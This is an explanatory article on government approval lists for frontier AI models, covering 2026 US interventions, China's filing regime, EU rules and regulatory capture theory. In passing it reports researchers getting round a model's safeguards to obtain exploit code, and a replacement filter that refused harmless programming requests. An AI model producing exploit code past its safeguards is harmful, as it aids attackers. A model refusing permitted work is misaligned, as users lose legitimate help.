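# Government whitelists of approved AI models: the risks of regulatory capture and market concentration

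## What is a government whitelist of AI models, and what is it for?

A government whitelist of AI models is a list of the models that people may release, buy or run, and the law bars the rest. A model is a trained program such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. A public authority, called the approval body, decides which models to add to the list and which to remove. Most proposals cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, so a hobbyist's small chatbot would not need approval.

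Lawyers call the general method approval regulation, and other industries have used it for decades. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes it as a system of licensing and certification that clears a product for development, production and marketing, and uses the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as templates. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an AI version, adds the key requirement that approval rest on experiments demonstrating the product's safety.

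### How a whitelist differs from other controls

Under a blacklist, any model is legal until the government lists it, and the government must justify listing it. Two American drafts from September and October 2026 work roughly this way. Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has circulated a draft that would let the government block a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people (*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, The News International, 2026).

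A whitelist puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose model stays off the market until the approval body approves it. Delays at an understaffed approval body therefore keep safe models off the market, whereas delays at an understaffed agency with a blacklist let dangerous models stay on it. The American drug law of 1938 fell between the two systems. It required evidence of safety before sale but allowed the sale if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not deny the application within 60 days.

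A registry lists models without approving or rejecting them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed one in which developers would report each qualifying model before deployment, along with its size, the computing power and data used to build it, and the results of any safety tests. They ruled out licensing requirements and mandatory standards. But they also wanted companies that use frontier models to verify that those models are registered, which brings a registry quite close to a whitelist. It would become one if the registrar could refuse to list a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a deliberate progression of this kind. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually might need the regulator's approval to begin a run. California, New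 York and Illinois have laws that require disclosure rather than approval, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sums up as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In voluntary testing, the government examines a model with the developer's consent. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the US administration has no authority to mandate such vetting, though existing agencies could offer a voluntary version. In practice, a request can come close to a requirement. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked companies to submit new models for review before release. Quartz (2026) reported that by July, OpenAI had accepted a government-curated list of who could use its model GPT-5.6, after federal officials pressed it to delay the release.

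Finally, a government can license the company. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI firms, noted that a regulator could license either an activity or the entity that carries it out. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue credentials to laboratories for work on "advanced" AI, and could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology develops (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). A whitelist entry, by contrast, covers one model, so a firm with ten approved models still has to apply for the eleventh.

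### Release, purchase and hardware

Somebody has to enforce the list somewhere, and the choice of place decides how far it reaches.

The most familiar kind of whitelist governs public release. A developer may not offer a model through an app, an API or a download until the approval body has listed it. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to the sale of medicines. They also note that it doesn't cover models stolen before release, or models a firm keeps in-house and uses to develop intellectual property that it then sells. They therefore suggest that developers might need a licence to develop a model as well as one to deploy it.

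A government purchasing list is much narrower, because it restricts only which models public agencies may buy. Anderljung and colleagues mention procurement requirements for high-stakes systems as a way to create demand for safety testing. A purchasing list is probably the easiest to set up, since a government needs less power to choose its own suppliers than to ban private sales. Its influence on the wider market depends on how much developers want public contracts.

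The most far-reaching way to enforce a whitelist is through hardware. Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, so a government could require that those chips, or the cloud companies that rent them out, handle only approved models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that work only when a verifier has approved the particular job, and firmware that would allow training only on models approved by an international authority. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes system software that would check the results of a model's safety evaluations, and hardware that would certify the work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a cruder tool, the expiring licence. A cryptographic key unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip slows or stops until its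 operator obtains another key.

These hardware schemes are still proposals, and the job-by-job version might require the verifier to see much of a developer's algorithms. Their advantage is clearest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and change them. A rule built into the chips would bind everyone who later tries to run such a model, whereas a release rule binds only whoever publishes it.

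### One model's passage through the list

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical approval body, the Federal AI Administration, and bases its procedure on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. The procedure is detailed enough to follow an imagined example through it, a model called Heron that a young company plans to build.

The company must first find out whether the rules apply. The *threshold for coverage* is 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training, and the company reports its planned total before it starts. No model had crossed that threshold in 2024. A fixed threshold becomes less suitable over time because better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with fewer operations, and cheaper chips let more small firms train models above the threshold. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that capabilities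 that cost over $150 million to train in 2024 would cost about $1 million by 2028. The approval body would want to raise the threshold to limit its workload, but also to lower it to catch every risk.

Heron is above the threshold, so its makers file a *submission*. It covers the design, the training data, the intended customers and the security of the data centres, and includes predictions of how well the model will perform at set points during training. A board of officials and independent experts examines the submission and must be satisfied before training may begin. If Heron then turns out to be far more capable than predicted, the board can order a pause.

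While the model trains, the company and the approval body agree on the standards it must meet. Aviation rules set specific standards, such as requiring emergency lighting to have power for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. An equivalent for Heron might be a limit on harmful answers in a standard bias test. The company runs most of the tests itself. The approval body repeats a sample, preferably without announcing which ones, and can add private tests, with full access to the model's internals.

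The board makes the *decision*. It can approve Heron, ask for more evidence, or find that the model fails a requirement. If the model fails, the company can change it and repeat much of the testing, or leave it unchanged and ask for approval for a narrower market.

Approval comes with conditions. Heron receives a deployment card that sets out the permitted uses, and any other deployment is illegal. Anderljung and colleagues outline how conditions might depend on a model's risk. A model with no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer might have to limit who receives the parameters and monitor the model closely for perhaps 12 months. A model with severe risks but some safe uses would require identity checks on customers and limits on modification. A model whose dangers nobody can reliably contain would stay off the market. A condition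 can also be a list of permitted customers. In summer 2026 the US Commerce Department restored access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved organisations, Quartz reported.

Some months later, the company wants to correct a flaw in Heron with a little more training, and the retrained model may no longer count as the one the board approved. *Certified Safe* would have the company notify the approval body, and evaluators would repeat some of the tests, depending on the size of the change, while Heron stays in service. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a light reassessment about every three months and another before any large update, though they concede that someone would need to define "large". *Re-approval after an update* matters because developers revise their models often, and under a strict reading every patch would have to wait for approval.

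The last step is *removal*. After an inspection, the approval body can fine the company or suspend or revoke the approval, much as aviation officials grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in January 2024. If Heron runs on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off. The Mythos 5 customers had lost access this way when an export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw that model and Fable 5 from all users worldwide. If Heron is open-weight, other people already have copies, and removal does little more than make those copies illegal to use.

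### The case for asking permission first

The argument for a whitelist starts from the fact that a developer collects most of the reward from a successful model, while the harm from a disastrous one, such as help with a biological weapon, would fall largely on people who never bought or used it. *Certified Safe* treats this as a market failure that seems to need direct regulation. Anderljung and colleagues say that lawsuits and fines after the event would be insufficient for harm that large.

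Buyers cannot provide the missing discipline either, because they cannot judge safety for themselves. *Certified Safe* opens with the case of S.E. Massengill, an American firm that in 1937 sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but had not tested for toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and over 100 people died, even though the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what was left. Congress passed a new drug law in 1938.

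The inspectors could collect the bottles, but a model can't be recalled once it has been leaked or published. Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues base their case on this problem of proliferation and two others. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release, when users find new techniques or connect the model to new tools. Determined users have also repeatedly got round the safeguards that developers add. If all of this holds, a government that waits for proof of harm will get it only after the copies have spread, so the only useful time to refuse approval is before release, or even before training.

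This is a strong argument for requiring approval, but it assumes that regulators can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In 1937 a toxicity test existed, but the firm had not run it, and an outside laboratory found the poison once it looked. Frontier models have no test of that quality. *Certified Safe* itself classes two tasks as "deep" challenges, its most serious category: writing a complete list of safety requirements, and showing that a model meets each of them. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, goes further and expects mandatory vetting to add little security while significantly harming innovation and competition.

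### The same gate for rivals

Supporters of prior approval recognised early that it could harm competition. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that it could centralise power in the licensed companies, that officials could abuse it, and that reliance on industry expertise could tilt the rules toward industry. That last danger is regulatory capture, the steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated firms. Anderljung's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which illustrates this reliance on industry.

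*Certified Safe* also names capture, and adds that even without capture, larger, older producers tend to get faster approvals and face a lighter burden of evidence. Such producers are incumbents, developers already established when a rule arrives or a rival tries to enter. If the list favours them, market concentration rises, meaning that a few firms hold more of the market. *Certified Safe* nonetheless grades the burden on small and entering firms as "shallow", or fixable with subsidies and extra help from the approval body. That seems too hasty, because a subsidy pays for Heron's tests but does nothing about a board that doubts an unfamiliar design or has learned from incumbents what a safe model looks like.

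The board has to use judgement because existing tests can't reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones. A perfect test would mostly remove the difficulty. A whitelist is made effective by the ban on unlisted models, the board's freedom to ask for more evidence, its power to withdraw a model overnight, and perhaps a lock in the chips. These features also give the board's judgement more force, so they could be used to keep out rivals as well as dangerous models. Deadlines and narrow criteria would protect Heron from an unfair refusal, but they would also help a reckless developer get approved.

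## Which governments already decide which models may be released or used?

Since 2023, China has required many AI services to pass an official check before launch. The United States has no such licensing requirement, and its government says it doesn't want one. Yet for several weeks in the summer of 2026, federal officials had a large say in who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

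### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to write a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack and to choose a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models get that label, after consulting other officials. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sending it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers and officials would choose those partners together.

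Participation was voluntary. According to the last clause of the section on testing, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only what the section authorises, and a later section preserves any power that agencies already hold under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

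Trump rejected an earlier draft of the order, which allowed 90 days for review, because he thought it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The final order left open what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials and a developer still disagreed about a flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the tests, had lost a third of its staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also noted that a voluntary system misses any major developer that declines to take part.

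### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations doing defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

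Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But in its letter, which Bloomberg published, the department did not explain what dangerous use the models made possible, so outsiders have little to compare with the company's account.

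Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Earlier that month, about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. The government's list was probably half as long, at about 100, and the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that it included federal agencies.

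The department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access the next day. Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside official testers, and a "significant" allocation of computing power. Some of this continued older cooperation and some was new. Axios found it unclear which changes had satisfied the department, so the next developer can't tell what it would have to do.

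### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 organisations, which it did not name.

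Accounts differ on how much the government decided. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI did little more than notify the government. The company told Fortune (2026) that it sent names and the government gave feedback. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to employees, quoted by Quartz (2026), that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably the better evidence, since Altman wrote it for staff who had to run the launch.

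Lutnick's role is less certain. A source told Axios that he discussed the model with Altman two days before the preview and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, but this doesn't show that he personally approved the 20 customers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department testing office, then examined GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not say what they were. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a "green light" from the administration, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Eight days earlier, Lutnick had publicly used the word "approve"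 about Fable.

In mid-July the government seemed ready to make the arrangement permanent. It launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that was supposed to coordinate the repair of software flaws under the June order. A person familiar with the plans told CNBC that the clearinghouse would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models, and according to another account, future rollouts would need explicit approval of each partner (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). The White House again said that timing and scope were for the companies to decide. The claims about future controls rest on anonymous sources, so they are weaker evidence than the Fable order or OpenAI's statement.

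### A rulebook nobody has published

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. The administration said its framework was ready but would not disclose what it contained, who had read it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The public knows about the framework only through leaks and briefings. Companies can submit closed models, whose parameters they keep private, for government review under agreed security terms. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the text also states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. Fortune (2026) described a 30-day review in high-security facilities with detailed access logs, during which even the developer's employees might have limited use of the model.

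Fortune found that some developers of open-weight models fear that leaving their models out of the framework will put them at a disadvantage, because customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. They are also unsure whether they could submit a model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

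The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it, including which models it covers. That autumn, senators and Anthropic were drafting bills that would at least put a power to block models into a statute.

### Why lawyers call it licensing

A licence is a permission without which an activity is illegal. By that definition, the United States does not license AI models. OpenAI could legally have refused to delay the launch of GPT-5.6.

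The argument for calling it *de facto* licensing is that a sensible developer will now ask officials before launching a model. Anthropic declined to pause Fable, and within days an order took the model away from every customer. The order's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, the Miami Herald reported. Any developer with a comparable model now has to expect the same. Asking first would delay a launch by a few weeks, while launching without asking would risk losing the product after customers have begun to depend on it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. Its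 author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would turn into compulsory preapproval.

OpenAI's conduct fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable order, and that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway. The evidence also comes from only two companies in one month, and the government used compulsion against only one of them.

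The "licensing" label seems fair for the strongest closed American models, though it suggests more order than there was. An ordinary licensing system has an application, a standard and a decision with reasons, and in June developers had none of these. This arrangement was also not a full whitelist, because the law did not bar unlisted models. Officials could block models case by case, and companies sought approval in advance because they feared being blocked.

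Transformer accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but made a related complaint that the Fable decision was not based on any agreed threshold or formal test. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the military use of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether it made the decision for safety reasons or out of hostility to the company.

### How far export law stretches

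The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive goods and technology, and it can privately inform a company that a particular export now needs a licence. It used this "is informed" procedure against Anthropic. Lawyers doubt that the procedure applies to this case, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

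The main difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. American law treats some transfers within the country as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague, the law may treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. But a deemed export requires a *release* of technology or source code, and a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's parameters, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this exchange a release is a considerable stretch. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

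Its best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If customers can copy a model's abilities this way, access begins to look like a transfer. But the regulations already exclude a similar case, finished programs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from a program to something like its source code, slowly and imperfectly.

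The order's second weakness was that it cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals, including civilians from countries outside that set. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law may be a stronger legal basis for controlling the model itself, though it doesn't settle what counts as an export.

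Other legal routes look no easier. The department could have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model parameters came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025. Emergency sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the last controls on Fable a week later. The case shows that export law can be effective for removing a model for a few weeks even when the legality of using it that way is doubtful. Anthropic had to obey at once, while a court would need weeks or months to decide whether it had to. The export-control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies, so a challenger must generally argue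 that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The doubts about legality still make export law a weak basis for a permanent approval system.

### China's filing system

China's system is older and far more explicit. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to tools that a company or laboratory develops and uses internally. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, including most general chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

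In practice, filing is a form of approval, because the provider can't launch until the regulator accepts the application. The provider submits a security assessment, information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions to the regulator's provincial office. Provincial officials test the model and pass the application to the national regulator, which makes the final decision and issues a filing number. A company that only builds an app on an already filed model can use a lighter provincial procedure called registration.

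The tests mostly concern what a model says. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, lists 31 risks, ranging from subversion of state power to discrimination and copyright infringement. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether. A similar national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

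The regulator had announced 302 accepted services by the end of 2024 and roughly 600 by November 2025. This is the existing regime closest to a whitelist, although it lists services rather than underlying models. A Chinese developer can read the pass marks before applying, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026. Publishing the criteria doesn't make them good, and these include political censorship.

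### Lists for government buyers

Other lists cover the state's own use of models. In 2026, Russia's Ministry of Digital Development drafted a bill that would create a register of "trusted" models for government information systems and important infrastructure. Security agencies would help check the models. Private citizens could presumably still use other models, so the whitelist would apply to sensitive uses rather than the whole market.

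American purchasing lists are looser still. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, added Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its main catalogue of approved suppliers, but agencies may also buy outside it. Cloud services generally need a separate security authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme with public requirements. A supplier that loses a federal contract can file a formal protest, a right that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had in the summer's talks over release.

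### Europe acts after release

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer doesn't need permission to put a general-purpose model on the market, even if the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting the criterion for systemic risk, and must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model meets the criterion if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*.

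Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, though a dangerous model may reach the public before this happens. If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gives reasons for its decisions, and developers can challenge them in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine.

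| System | Who decides | Are the criteria public? | Can a developer appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review, 2026 | The NSA director labels models; officials and developers choose early users | No. The benchmark is classified, and the framework was still unpublished on 13 October 2026 | No known procedure; the order creates no right enforceable in court |
| US export controls, as used on Fable and Mythos | Commerce Department | The regulations are public, but no published test shows when a model is too dangerous | In court, on limited grounds |
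| US government purchasing | General Services Administration and individual agencies | Mostly | Yes, through contract protests |
| China's filing of public AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China, after provincial review | Yes, including pass marks | No special route in the 2023 measures |
| Russia's proposed register of trusted models | Government bodies, with security agencies | Not settled in the draft | Not settled in the draft |
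| EU AI Act, after release | European Commission | Yes, in the law and a published code of practice | Yes, in the EU's courts |

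## How could AI developers capture the approval body?

An approval body has to rely on help from the companies it regulates, because they know how their models were trained, own most of the computers that can run them, and employ many of the people qualified to test them. Officials who depend on this help may come to judge a dangerous model, or a promising rival, much as the leading companies would, even without bribery.

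### Concentrated gains, scattered costs

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He became closely associated with the idea because of this article, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

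Stigler's reasoning drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a mass of consumers (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a rule keeps out new AI developers and lets three incumbents charge each of 100 million users $6 more a year. The incumbents would gain $600 million, or $200 million each if they split it evenly, so each could sensibly spend millions on lobbyists. A user would spend an hour writing to a legislator to save $6. Most wouldn't bother, and many would never learn that the rule had raised the price.

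Few companies build frontier models, so the industry is compact, like those Stigler described. But its opponents are better organised than the consumers in his account. Banks and software firms want cheap models, while venture investors want room for start-ups and can pay for their own lobbyists. Stigler's argument is a good reason to watch the leading developers closely, but it doesn't establish that they will capture the approval body.

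Stigler is best known for describing how firms use strict rules to keep newcomers out. Firms can also capture a regulator to weaken its rules, and a whitelist would let an incumbent benefit from both strict and weak rules. The incumbent would want the board to demand extensive evidence from an unfamiliar company, such as the maker of the imaginary model Heron, and to renew the incumbent's own approvals quickly.

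### What the company knows and the regulator doesn't

The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built mathematical models around a company's private information. In a simple version, the company knows its true costs and the government doesn't, so the government has to allow a price high enough for a high-cost company. A low-cost company keeps the difference as extra profit. If an agency sometimes discovers the true costs, the low-cost company has a reason to pay for the agency's silence, up to the amount of that profit.

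The same reasoning applies to danger instead of cost. If an honest safety finding would delay an incumbent's model by four months, and each month of delay costs the incumbent $50 million, then the evaluator's silence is worth up to $200 million to the incumbent. The incumbent could reward the evaluator with something as ordinary as a well-paid job two years later. Silence is safest when the evaluator had little independent information, because then nobody can show what the evaluator knew.

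Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, count this work among the closest mathematical treatments of capture, but object that it offers no empirical test and applies poorly to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. That criticism seems fair for AI, where the more likely problem is information capture, which requires no payment and works through the regulator's dependence on firms for facts, tests and expertise. For example, if only the developer can explain a strange test result, officials will tend to accept the developer's explanation.

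### An honest regulator can still favour known firms

Stigler recommended inferring a rule's purpose from its effects. On this view, if a rule helps large firms, they probably obtained it for that reason. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows why this inference can fail. It models a regulator, based loosely on the FDA, that guards its reputation for safety. The regulator faces no organised pressure from producers, although patients may press it to hurry.

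The regulator watches a series of tests. The harm it has observed by time *t* is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the product's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ sets the size of that noise. The regulator sees X but not μ. At each moment it can approve the product or wait for more data. Reversing an approval would be costly, so the regulator doesn't approve as soon as the benefits seem to outweigh the danger. It waits until they also outweigh the value of what it could still learn.

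That value is smaller when the regulator already knows the company. In a simplified calculation, let *v* be the variance of the board's initial estimate of a model's danger, a measure of how unsure the board is, and let the result of each month of testing have a variance of 1. After *t* months the remaining variance is 1/(1/*v* + *t*). Suppose the board decides once this falls to 0.1. For an incumbent whose earlier models the board has examined, *v* might be 0.2, and the review takes five months. For Heron, whose makers the board doesn't know, *v* is 1 and the review takes nine months. Heron's review takes four months longer even though the board applied the same rule to both companies and wanted only to avoid mistakes.

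Carpenter's own rule is more flexible than a fixed target, because his regulator also considers how dangerous the product looks so far. His results are also stronger, in that firms that submit many products can expect faster and more likely approval even when their safety record is worse than the industry average. The first products to treat a disease get shorter expected reviews than later ones, even if the later ones are better. Delay also favours large firms, since a start-up may run out of money while it waits. Carpenter cites a study by Mary Olson of drugs approved between 1990 and 1992, in which firms with more employees and more applications got faster decisions. Capture could explain that pattern, but so could a regulator that treats experience as a sign of quality.

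If large developers wait five months for a place on the whitelist and newcomers wait nine, the gap alone is very weak evidence of capture. It still puts the newcomers at a disadvantage, and lobbying could widen it.

### What an accusation of capture has to show

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission would satisfy the public demand for supervision, though its supervision would be almost entirely nominal, and that it would increasingly adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. Testing his prediction requires examining the commission's decisions.

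They make the same complaint about more recent scandals, in which inspectors socialised with oil managers or a telecommunications commissioner left for a company she had regulated. Capture is plausible in such cases, but they compare the evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which would justify questioning the son but wouldn't be enough to convict him. A rule that suits large firms may also survive because legislatures change slowly or because the public likes it.

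Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show that a rule or decision departs from a defensible account of the public interest, that it moved toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry's efforts caused the move. Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a similar definition for AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Under their definition, successful lobbying for a good rule isn't capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence.

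The public interest is the hardest part to define for AI. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 goals, including harm prevention, innovation, privacy and competitiveness. A slow, strict approval body might prevent harm but hinder innovation. People who disagree about the goals will therefore disagree about whether the industry has captured the approval body.

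### What the leading developers asked for in 2026

Between early June and mid-July 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published plans for regulating their own industry.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. Federal agencies could use only frontier systems that had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which is close to a government purchasing list.

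Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further eight days later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release or reverse it.

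Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* summarised this as an agency that could block models from its first day. But in the accompanying policy document, Anthropic (2026) offered a range of options and suggested that governments might start with a lighter one. For example, an agency might have to go to court to stop a release, or might be able to act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an outside assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe.

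Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose a different template, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a similar standards body for AI, whose board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the body would be running a whitelist, because a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

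Sam Altman of OpenAI also argued in the *Financial Times* for an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Axios, the forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance.

Hassabis's plan probably came closest to adoption. He told Axios that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Within a week, the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator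 Stalls*.

### Where influence could enter a decision

The *threshold* determines which companies need approval. Anthropic's version covers developers whose models need more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academia, government and civil society. A large company can send specialists to every review, but a start-up or a charity can rarely afford to.

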